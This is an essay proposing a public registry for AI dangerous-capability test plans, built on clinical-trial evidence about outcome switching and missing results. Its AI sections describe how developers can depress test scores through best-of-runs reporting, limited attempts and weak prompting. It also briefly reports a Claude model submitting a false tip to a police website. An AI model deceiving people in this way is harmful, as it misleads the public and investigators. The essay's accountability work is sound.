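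It wrote a letter to the journal about each one, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that they "will not ordinarily consider letters that simply note discrepancies with the trial registration". The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. Editors at both journals also said they lacked space for every planned outcome, though papers across the five journals included hundreds of unplanned ones.

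The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right, but CONSORT already allows researchers to change outcomes, and an honest change takes only a sentence or two to report. The Oxford team added two unplanned outcomes to its own study and declared both.

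### The fall in successful heart trials

Heart disease trials provide evidence that fixing outcomes in advance matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, 2 (8%) did. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

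Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials, which is not far from the old rate.

Other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and Kaplan and Irvin accept this as a possible explanation. The institute also became more involved in running the trials it funded. Fewer new heart drugs were reaching the market, though nearly all these trials tested treatments researchers had already studied. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause, because the share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after).

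The earlier trials more often measured stand-ins for health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But easier measures can't explain most of the fall in the success rate, based on a rough check of the paper's tables. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack, 7 of 14 earlier ones succeeded, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

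A more serious problem is that many of the later trials probably registered after they had started, since 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registering partway through a trial prevents researchers from switching outcomes only if they have not yet seen the results. Registration may well have caused part of the fall, but the study can't show how much, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it proves causation.

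### Whether switching has declined

Recent trials show no clear improvement. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues drew a random sample of trials published in 2024. Of the 130 they could assess, 69 had registered on time, and in 24 of these (35%) the published primary outcome differed substantially from the registered one. That is close to the 31% in the 2009 study. The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 47%. It also covers journals of every quality, while the 2009 study covered only leading ones, so the comparison could hide an improvement at leading journals.

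*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,746 trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, and found that changes were less common in trials registered more recently. But a trial registered in 2015 could be in the sample only if it finished within about two years, and researchers have less time to make changes in a short trial.

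Switching is also common where researchers observe patients without assigning them to treatments. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* covers 124 such studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers switched outcomes in 60 of them (48%) and explained why in two of those. American law does not require researchers to register such studies, so many of those who switched outcomes had probably registered by choice.

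### A change history needs a reader

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of a record, but this doesn't stop a sponsor from editing the registered outcome to fit the results before submitting a paper. The paper will then match the latest version, and only someone who opens earlier versions will notice. In a random sample of 292 trials, Holst and colleagues found 41 (14%) with changes that were visible only in the history. Most were small, such as a new time point, but 13 were major. Across the whole sample, 161 trials changed a primary outcome at some stage, and only two of the resulting papers reported the change.

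The gap was wider in the 122 COVID-19 drug trials covered by *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*. Researchers changed the primary outcome in 71% of trials between the first and last registry versions, but in only 7% between the last version and the paper. A reviewer who compared the paper with only the last registry version would have missed most of the changes.

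Anthropic made a similar change to its AI safety policy. The first version, from 2023, promised to define the tests for its fourth level of danger before the company trained models at the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, pointed out that the company had dropped this promise. The policy's version history page did not highlight the change. A marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it, but few people were likely to find it there.

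A registry can make changes much easier to detect if its software shows each result beside the plan that was in force when testing began and highlights every later edit. Fixed fields also help. Two of Holst's reviewers, working independently, agreed more closely when they compared registry versions (0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than when they compared registry entries with papers (0.46). An official comparing a plan with a long system card would probably have the same trouble.

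Someone must also be assigned to read the highlighted edits. None of the five journals seems to have given anyone this job. The workload is manageable. If 30 developers each register ten versions a year, and each comparison takes seven hours, as COMPare's slowest did, the total is 2,100 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time job.

### What an AI plan has to fix

An AI developer has more ways to change a result than a drug company does. It wants a high score on a programming test, but it can want a low score on a test of whether the model can break into networks, because a low score may let it avoid adding safeguards.

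A developer can get a lower score by running the test several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose a model would take control of 11 of 40 networks on average, one more than Larkmoor's limit. If the outcome on each network is independent of the others, a single run has about a 44% chance of ending at 10 or below. With three runs, the chance that at least one ends within the limit rises to about 82%. The plan therefore has to state how many times the developer will run the test, and the developer has to report every run.

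The number of attempts allowed within a run matters even more. If a model takes over a network on 10% of its attempts, it will take over about 4 of 40 networks when it gets one attempt at each. It will take over about 16 if it gets five attempts at each and only one has to succeed. Both results are accurate, but only the second exceeds a limit of 10.

Prompting effort is harder to define. A developer can get a low score, deliberately or not, by putting little work into the model's tools and instructions. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a review of its own testing that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. A plan can specify the tools, the engineers' time and the computing budget, though not the engineers' skill.

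The plan must also identify the exact model, because a developer has many checkpoints to choose from. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the software checked the model's identifier after every request and stopped if it did not match the planned version. Before collecting any data, the researchers also locked the prompts, the pass and fail criteria, and the scripts that judged the answers.

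The last two items are the pass mark and the action that follows from the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built a test registered, before building it, what it would measure and what claim it would support.

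Without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether a developer kept its word. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic chose to make a real sacrifice by delaying the model, but its condition for waiting longer sets a date without saying how progress will be measured, so in January only Anthropic will be able to say whether the progress is sufficient.

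A registry can't easily detect a test that a developer ran privately before filing its plan. One partial remedy is to file the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a study that did this. The researchers tried out their method on 14 existing models, registered the final protocol on 25 March 2026, and stated which future models would count. They used the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, for the main test and five later models to check whether the finding held up. A developer could file the plan for its next model when it releases the current one.

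### Safety rules that changed near a release

AI companies have changed their own thresholds and commitments several times since 2025. They usually published the changes with a date, which most of the trial researchers did not do. The timing of these changes and the reasons for them still deserve scrutiny.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision also excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and anyone a state had compromised. About a week later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. Anthropic described the revision as minor in its version log, while critics said the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. In its defence, Anthropic was not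 yet sure that the model needed ASL-3 protection and applied it as a precaution. A registry should still flag such a change, because outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether the company would have made it without an upcoming launch.

Anthropic made a much larger change in 2026, when it replaced the whole policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" by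 itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That may be true, but the downside of acting on a result is a separate problem from a faulty test. An amendment form should require the developer to state which problem it is claiming. Experts can check whether a test is faulty, but the public and its representatives should decide whether competition justifies weaker safeguards.

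Developers should also have to state on the form whether a change makes the threshold easier or harder to reach. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That entry doesn't show whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach, so a reader has to study the marked-up policy to find out.

OpenAI accepted an unwelcome result under its safety rules even while it was revising them. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It had just found that its coming Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was doing so because most of the text dated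 from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

### When the test is the problem

Developers can fairly object that a plan fixed in advance may commit them to a bad test. For example, SWE-bench Verified was long a standard measure of programming ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI's page about the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

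A developer can also underestimate its model when it writes the test plan. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer learns during testing that its model is more capable than expected, officials should want the developer to add harder tests immediately.

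Developers must therefore be able to amend their plans without needing prior approval. The registry would date each amendment and keep the old version public. It could again follow the physics study, whose researchers, if they found a flaw after running an experiment, left the original plan on file as the reference for everything they had run under it.

The developer should also have to say which results its staff had already seen when it filed the amendment. An amendment filed before anyone has a score is usually harmless. One filed afterwards may still be right, but readers need the scores under both the old and new plans, so the developer should report both if the old test still runs.

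Stricter rules make sense for changes to the limit and the action. A developer that has seen the score knows how far to move the limit to pass, so a more lenient limit filed at that point should apply only to the next version of the model. If the old limit was plainly a mistake, an outside reviewer could approve an exception and publish the reason. A stricter limit could take effect immediately.

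This would be new work for developers, though of a familiar kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company updates the framework and approves changes to it. Under a registry, developers would keep a similar record of changes to each model's tests.

### Larkmoor's plan and one honest amendment

Larkmoor files its plan for Heron 1.1 on 17 September 2027, three days before the first test. The plan covers nine tests, and the entry for the fourth reads as follows.

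| Item | Entry for test 4 |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take over a company network without human help? |
| Test | 40 simulated networks; Larkmoor files a digital fingerprint of the test files |
| Model version | The checkpoint Larkmoor intends to release; a new test if it trains the model further |
| Runs and attempts | One full run; five attempts per network; one success is enough |
| Conditions | Tools on, safeguards off; up to eight hours per attempt |
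| Prompting effort | Two engineers spend ten working days improving prompts and tools on separate practice networks |
| Limit | 10 networks |
| Action above the limit | Only vetted customers get help with hacking, from the day of release |
| Reporting | Every attempt, including crashed ones, by the release date |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the test files. It reveals nothing about the networks, which Larkmoor keeps secret so that future models can't train on them. The code would change if anyone altered a file, so an auditor could later use it to confirm that Larkmoor ran the test it had planned.

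In October, engineers practising on the older Heron discover that three of the 40 networks are impossible to break into, because a setup error left their main servers switched off. Larkmoor files an amendment:

| Item | Amendment 1 to test 4, 14 October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Change | Replaces three faulty networks with three working ones from the same supplier |
| Kind of reason | Faulty test |
| Evidence | Server logs, available to the registry's staff |
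| Results already seen | An early checkpoint of Heron 1.1 took over 7 of the original 40 networks on 20 September |
| Likely effect | Makes a high score more likely |
| Limit and action | Unchanged |
| Reporting | Scores on both the original and the amended set |

In November, the release version of Heron 1.1 takes control of 9 of the original networks and 11 of the amended set. The second result exceeds Larkmoor's own limit, so the company has to vet customers before helping them with hacking. Larkmoor could have avoided this by keeping quiet about the faulty servers and reporting 9, instead of repairing the test.

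Suppose that Larkmoor then files a second amendment, on 20 November, raising the limit from 10 to 12. Its reason is that real companies defend their networks better than the simulated ones, which may be true. The registry would publish the new limit with its date, next to the score of 11 that Larkmoor had already seen. The new limit would apply from the next version, so Heron 1.1 would still go on sale with the vetting in place.

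## Getting missing results filed

A dated plan lets readers see whether Larkmoor has changed the limit for Heron 1.1, but only once Larkmoor has filed a score. A developer that dislikes a result can also leave it unreported. Sponsors of clinical trials have done this for decades, and in the case of antidepressants, researchers have measured how badly it misled doctors.

### What missing results did to antidepressants

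To get a new drug approved, a company must give the FDA the results of all its later-stage trials, so the agency's files include trials that never reach a journal. Turner and colleagues' *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared those files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that made the drug look effective, and three were published in articles that agreed with the FDA's judgment.

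In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful. The FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) successful. The drugs also appeared 32% more effective overall in the journals than in the FDA's data, and 69% more effective for the drug with the largest gap.

Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or editors had rejected them. The FDA had the results of all 74 trials, but doctors were still misled. The same could happen in AI if developers send complete test results to a regulator that keeps them confidential.

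Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). They still exaggerated the newer drugs' effect, but by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

Most of the trials still missing were of one drug, vilazodone. The FDA's files contain seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, and journals published only the two positive ones. The update's list gives registry numbers only for the published two, so a doctor who suspected a gap would probably not have found the other five in a registry either.

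The journal editors' registration rule and FDAAA both came into force between the two groups of drugs, but the comparison can't show that they caused the improvement because it covers only four new drugs. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished.

### How many results are missing

| Register and date | Trials due to report | Filed on time | Filed at all |
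|---|---|---|---|
| EU Clinical Trials Register, 2018 | 7,274 | Not given | 49.5% |
| ClinicalTrials.gov, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| CTIS, November 2025 | 234 | 49.6% | 58.1% in full |
| ClinicalTrials.gov, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) gives the first full count under the 2017 American rule. By 16 September 2019, sponsors had filed results for 2,686 of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, 1,722 of them on time, and had filed none for the other 1,523. Half of all the trials had results within 424 days of the primary completion date, 59 days past the limit, so many late sponsors were just slow to file.

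In 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of trials had no results filed, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 count. Reporting has probably improved, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because older trials have had years longer to file and the FDA did not publish the total number of trials it counted. If the 3,000 or so trials in its March messages are roughly the ones missing results, the total was about 10,000.

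Results come late even for successful drugs. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Robert Kaplan (2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year on average to appear. Some of that delay was probably legal, since a company seeking approval can postpone reporting its results.

*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018), another study from Goldacre's Oxford team, found that about half of the trials due to report results on the older of Europe's two registers had not done so. Companies had reported results for 68.1% of their due trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%, according to Physician's Weekly.

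The newer register, CTIS, was meant to improve reporting. The first study of it covers the first 234 drug trials due to report there and was led by Till Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED and works at the Karolinska Institutet. Bruckner writes in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that sponsors had reported 116 trials on time and 20 late, and had not fully reported the other 98. In a letter to the EMA, the campaign group Health Action International (2026) writes that 47 of the 98 had no scientific results, 47 had a document without basic figures, and 4 lacked only the summary for lay readers.

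These figures make CTIS look worse than the American registry partly because Bruckner's team opened the documents, whereas DeVito and colleagues counted any submission. By that looser standard, 187 of the 234 European trials (80%) had filed something. But Bruckner's team checked for only two of the 24 items the law requires, as Citeline points out, so full compliance is probably lower than 49.6%.

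Bruckner (2026) wrote to Germany's medicines regulator that 9 of the 30 trials it supervised were in breach in November 2025. The letter's main text describes the results of all nine as missing, but its appendix shows that two had reported in full, though late. This mistake is more likely when a register uses a single label for late and missing results.

### Why companies file more than universities

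In France, companies shared results within three years for 69% of their trials that ended in 2021, while universities, hospitals and other academic sponsors did so for 21%, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2024* (2025). The ministry counts journal articles as well as registry results, as the next edition makes clear, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) presents the figures as shares of results in registries.

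That edition, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), covers trials that ended in 2022. Both groups had improved, to 77% for companies and 30% for academic sponsors. The breakdown is more surprising:

| Trials that ended in 2022 | Companies | Academic sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Results only in a registry | 48% | 2% |
| Results only in a journal | 11% | 27% |
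| Results in both | 18% | 1% |
| Total | 77% | 30% |

Companies and academic sponsors published similar shares of their trials in journals, 29% and 28%. The whole gap comes from registries, where companies posted results for 66% of their trials and academic sponsors for 3%. The law probably didn't require posting for some of these trials. Still, academic sponsors evidently consider a trial finished once the journal article is out, which is understandable because researchers advance their careers through articles rather than registry entries.

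Staffing also matters. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres, found that 81.5% of centres with more than 1,000 registry records had an electronic system for managing them, compared with 27.9% of centres with fewer than 100. Even centres in a large NIH research programme typically had little more than half of one employee's time for this work.

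In the American data, a sponsor's size was more strongly associated with reporting than whether it was a company. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting were 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. The odds were 62% higher for companies than for other sponsors. The US government's trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

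However, overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if the sponsor was a company. One possible explanation is that universities miss deadlines because they are disorganised and catch up later, while a company with a compliance department misses one because it has abandoned the product or dislikes the result. The study doesn't test this. If it is right, a missing result from an AI developer is more worrying than one from a university hospital, because nearly all registrants in an AI registry will be large companies that can afford compliance staff.

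### What got sponsors to file

The best evidence is for reminder emails. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers randomly chose some Phase IV trials, which study drugs already on the market, and sent the responsible parties a personalised email about their legal duty to file results, as Applied Clinical Trials reported at the time. Six months later, 24% of the trials in the email group had results in the registry, compared with 14% of the rest, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. Because the emails were assigned at random, they very probably caused the difference. But they changed the outcome for only about one trial in ten, and about three-quarters of the trials in the email group still had no results in the registry.

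Public trackers put pressure on sponsors by naming them. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run by the Bennett Institute in Oxford, lists American trials by sponsor, with each trial's status and the number of days it is overdue. Its European counterpart, the EU TrialsTracker, counts a trial as due one year after the latest end date in the register. No official has to decide whether a trial is due, and sponsors can compare their own position with their rivals'.

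In January 2019, the chair of the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to 41 universities and quoted each one's reporting rate from the tracker (Bennett Institute, *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data*, 2019). *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the committee wanted full compliance by that summer. The committee also questioned universities and hospitals at a public hearing in October.

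Between January and October, the share of due trials with results rose from 48.1% to 63.9% at British universities and hospital trusts, according to Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. Some sponsors went from 0% to 100%, though 33 trusts and 6 universities were still at 0%. By May 2021, the most active British non-commercial sponsors had reached 94%, compared with 58% for their German counterparts and lower shares for those in Spain, France and the Netherlands.

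The contrast with other countries suggests that something in Britain worked, but it doesn't show what. The tracker, the letters, the AllTrials campaign and the threat of a hearing coincided, and there was no comparison group of British universities without them. A witness from AllTrials told the House of Commons committee that institutions that were asked for help had also described the barriers they faced, so practical support may also have helped.

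A tracker seems to do little by itself. The Oxford team had one running for US trials by January 2019, yet the share of trials reported on time did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019. No congressional committee seems to have taken up the figures as the British committee did.

The British gains may also have been limited to the trials under scrutiny. The Health Research Authority's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* reports that, in a later survey of British trials, 32% of sponsors said they had put results on a public registry, 44% said they had not, and the rest sent no final report. The Authority later planned to list sponsors that admit to not publishing.

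Regulators' letters have a similar record. The EMA gave national regulators lists of overdue trials in the older EU register, and the national regulators contacted the sponsors. Reporting improved afterwards, according to TranspariMED research covered by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* describes a report that also credits direct contact. These are before-and-after comparisons, and some come from campaigners who had asked for the letters.

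Funders have more leverage because they can withhold money. In February 2020, Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) began temporarily suspending funds for trials that broke its registration rules. The MRC reports that 98% of its trials have fully complied since then, up from 56% before. The threat of suspension probably caused much of this increase, given how large it was and how closely it was tied to the change. But registering a trial takes only an afternoon, so we can't assume that the same threat would get 98% of results filed.

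### What the EMA began in 2026 and left out

On 15 June 2026, Health Action International and 19 other groups asked the EMA's management board to act on the CTIS findings before the problem grew. CTIS held more than 8,400 relevant trials, and nearly all of them had yet to report results. The groups asked for reminders, visible compliance data, quality checks on results, a clear procedure for extensions, and public tracking of progress.

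The European Medicines Agency and its partners replied within three weeks. Their *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), dated 2 July, said that CTIS now emails its users directly as well as alerting them inside the system, and that national regulators can see whether trials in their country have reported on time. The agency had also revised its guidance and planned a campaign aimed at sponsors. By the end of 2026, its quarterly reports would include the number of trials with results.

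TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* praised the agency's speed but noted that the public still can't see which sponsors or countries are behind on reporting, and that nobody has taken responsibility for checking what sponsors upload. TranspariMED suspects that some national regulators would rather keep their own performance hidden.

The reply has two smaller omissions that matter for anyone copying the scheme. It doesn't mention the procedure for extensions, and it promises a quarterly count of trials with results but not the number of trials that were due. Readers need both numbers to judge compliance, because the count will rise as more trials finish even if compliance falls.

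The agency has therefore adopted emails, the measure with the best evidence, but not the public naming that accompanied Britain's larger gains. It will be hard to tell whether the emails work, because all sponsors seem to be getting them at about the same time. The agency could have tested their effect at no extra cost by emailing a randomly chosen half of sponsors first. A new AI registry will have too few developers for such an experiment to be convincing, so it will have to rely on evidence from medicine.

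### Late, thin and missing system cards

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate for AI system cards, because no register records when each one was due. But some were clearly late or missing in 2025, before any American state required a report at release.

OpenAI launched its deep research agent on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and called the release experimental. The model card followed on 16 April and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for testing for dangerous abilities. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and the model card is dated 20 August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and never wrote a card for it. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

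Delays of three to six weeks are trivial by medicine's standards, but they are harder to justify for AI models. A trial sponsor needs time to analyse its data, whereas a developer that tests before release should already have its scores on release day, since it needs them to decide whether to release. The delays also matter because millions of people can use a model in its first six weeks, and by then the developer may be close to replacing it.

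Google called a release "experimental" and OpenAI judged that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. With these excuses, each company decided for itself whether a report was due. California's transparency reports, which became mandatory in January 2026, remove some of that discretion. A registry should remove the rest by basing the duty to report on declared compute and public access, whatever the developer calls the release.

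Two cases in 2026 fell outside any release deadline: OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and a false tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

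The tip would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident under New York's law, so the 72-hour deadline would not have applied. Even a broader rule might not have helped much, because if the clock starts when the developer discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring can take two months to notice and still file on time. The registry's incident entry should give both the date of the event and the date of discovery. Officials could then see from repeated long gaps between the two that a developer needs better monitoring, without having to prove that it missed a deadline.

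### Deadlines that run without an official

A deadline works best when it depends on an event the registry can observe. In medicine, sponsors report their own primary completion dates. In the EU's older register, missing and contradictory entries sometimes made it impossible to tell whether a trial was overdue. DeVito and colleagues explain that under American law, a sponsor that appears overdue because of its own bad data is still in breach. An AI registry should adopt the same rule.

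A model registry can also tie its deadlines to an event that anyone can see, the model's release. Release should mean the first day that people outside the company, other than testers under contract, can use the model. The results of every planned test should be due that day, with no grace period. The company can explain the results in the system card, but it should file the scores in the registry.

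If a model is never released, its release can't trigger the deadline for filing results. Results could instead be due at release or 180 days after the developer files its evaluation plan, whichever comes first. The registry's software records the date of that filing. The 180 days is a guess that officials should revise with experience. Larkmoor released Heron 1.1 75 days after filing its plan, so the limit would leave an ordinary developer plenty of time.

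Software should automatically mark a missing result "overdue" at midnight after its deadline. If 30 developers each registered ten versions a year, with nine tests per version, the registry would have 2,700 results to track annually, far too many for a small office to chase by hand. Automating the status also protects officials from accusations of favouritism. The software would send reminders 30 days and 7 days before each deadline to the developer's accountable officer rather than to a shared mailbox, which is easy to ignore.

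Developers will sometimes have a good reason for delay. For example, a test might reveal an unrepaired flaw in another company's software, or a supplier might withdraw the test. American law allows for justified delays with time-limited certificates, which 666 trials held when DeVito and colleagues counted them. An AI registry could grant a 60-day certificate, renewable once, if the developer applies before the deadline and gives a reason. When the certificate expires, the result automatically becomes overdue.

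A strict deadline gives developers a reason to plan fewer tests, since they must file every planned result on release day. Officials can partly counter this by comparing a developer's plan with its previous plan and with other developers' plans.

For Heron 1.1, the rules would produce the following timeline.

| Date | Event | Status in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2027 | Larkmoor files its plan | Nine results due at release, or by 15 March 2028 |
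| 1 November | Software sends the first reminder | Nine results due on 1 December, the planned release date |
| 8 November | The supplier withdraws test 7 | No change |
| 22 November | Larkmoor applies for more time, and staff grant 60 days from release | Test 7 delayed until 30 January 2028, with the reason |
| 24 November | Software sends the second reminder | Eight results due on 1 December |
| 1 December | Larkmoor releases Heron 1.1 and files eight results | Eight filed on time |
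| 14 January 2028 | Larkmoor amends its plan to name a replacement for test 7 | Still delayed until 30 January |
| 31 January | The certificate has expired | Test 7 overdue by one day |
| 18 February | Larkmoor files the replacement's result | Test 7 filed 19 days late |

The final status for test 7 still shows that the result was filed 19 days late, which distinguishes it from results that were on time and results that are missing. An official might reasonably decide that a 19-day delay on a withdrawn test does not warrant a letter. The decision would be different if test 7 were still overdue in June, or if all of Larkmoor's late results concerned hacking.

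Suppose Larkmoor is unhappy with Heron 1.1 in November and drops it. Larkmoor would have 30 days to file a short closing entry, including the 11 networks in test 4. The tests it never ran would change to "not run, model closed". Larkmoor could not close these tests if its staff were still using the model extensively. If it later revived the model, the tests would become due again at release.

Larkmoor could drop the model without the registry finding out, but the 180 days would still run because they began when it filed its plan. On 16 March 2028, all nine lines would become overdue, and Larkmoor would have to file the results, close the record or explain why it had done neither.

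## Checking that entries are true

Larkmoor filed its result for test 4 on the day it was due, reporting that Heron 1.1 had taken over 11 of 40 simulated networks. That entry is complete if Larkmoor has filled in every required part, such as the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. It is consistent if the parts don't contradict each other, as they would if the entry gave a score of 11 but said the model stayed within its limit of 10. It is true if the model took over 11 networks under the reported conditions. Software can find most gaps and a trained reader can find most contradictions, but confirming that an entry is true requires evidence from outside the entry.

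### What American reviewers send back

ClinicalTrials.gov's software blocks a sponsor from submitting an entry if required information is missing. Staff at the National Library of Medicine then review the submitted entry and label each problem they find as "major", which the sponsor must address, or "advisory", which it may ignore, according to the registry's presentation *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019).

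In the presentation's example, a trial of a drug called Remuverol, the sponsor's table lists 5 patients with a "performance status" of 0 at the start of the trial, 23 with 1 and one with 2. A reader can't tell whether 0 means healthy or close to death. The reviewer marks this as a major issue, and the sponsor adds that the scale runs from 0 (fully active) to 4 (completely disabled). An AI developer that reported a "risk level of 2" without defining the scale should get the same comment.

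Most first submissions of results have a problem of this kind. In *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, Dobbins, Cox and colleagues found major issues in 240 of 358 (67%) over four weeks in summer 2015. They sorted the issues in 215 submissions. The most common were an invalid or inconsistent unit of measurement (40%), too little information about a scale (26%), contradictions within the entry (24%), and written results or conclusions (22%), which the database does not accept. Submissions from companies averaged 1.9 kinds of major issue and the rest averaged 2.5, so professional staff help less than one might expect. The percentages for each kind of issue are approximate because the team did not choose the 215 submissions at random.

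Twelve kinds of problem made up 85% of the total. A new registry could therefore write software rules for the most common ones within its first year or two. AI developers are used to reporting in prose, so entries that give conclusions in place of data would probably be more common in AI than in medicine.

Review usually takes two to five business days for a registration and up to 30 days for results, according to CU Anschutz's *How long will it take for my study to be posted publicly* (2021), a guide from a Colorado medical campus. If the sponsor has to correct the results, staff review them again. Since 2020, the library has posted results from trials covered by the 2017 rule even if the review is unfinished, with a short comment next to each major problem.

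An AI registry should post results faster than a clinical trial registry does, because people can use a model from the day of its release. It could publish each entry immediately with the label "not yet reviewed" and add the reviewers' comments as they come in.

TranspariMED, citing Bruckner's study of CTIS, puts the cost of the American reviews at up to $14.5 million a year. That figure may cover more than reading entries. The National Library of Medicine reported in *Supporting Statement A* (2020), a filing to the White House budget office, that all of ClinicalTrials.gov cost $10.9 million a year. About $6.3 million of this paid for 39 reviewers, analysts, administrators and project managers. The library expected about 19,400 new registrations and 10,100 new sets of results a year, so these staff cost about $210 per new submission, not counting updates.

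Sponsors spend far more on filing than the government spends on review. The library estimated that they would need more than a million hours a year to enter and update their records, at a cost of $99.9 million. Once a law requires companies to file, reviewing the filings adds little to the total cost.

### Results documents that nobody opened

CTIS, the EU's newer register, lets sponsors upload their results as documents. Bruckner and colleagues checked the 187 trials that had a scientific results document and found that 47 of them, a quarter, left out the number of participants, the data for at least one primary outcome, or both.

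According to Health Action International, some of the documents stated that the sponsor was still analysing the results or had never analysed them. Others described the outcomes vaguely or had key figures blacked out, and a few left it unclear whether the trial had enrolled anyone. Bruckner says this happened because regulators never looked inside the files, so researchers could upload "literally any junk in PDF format".

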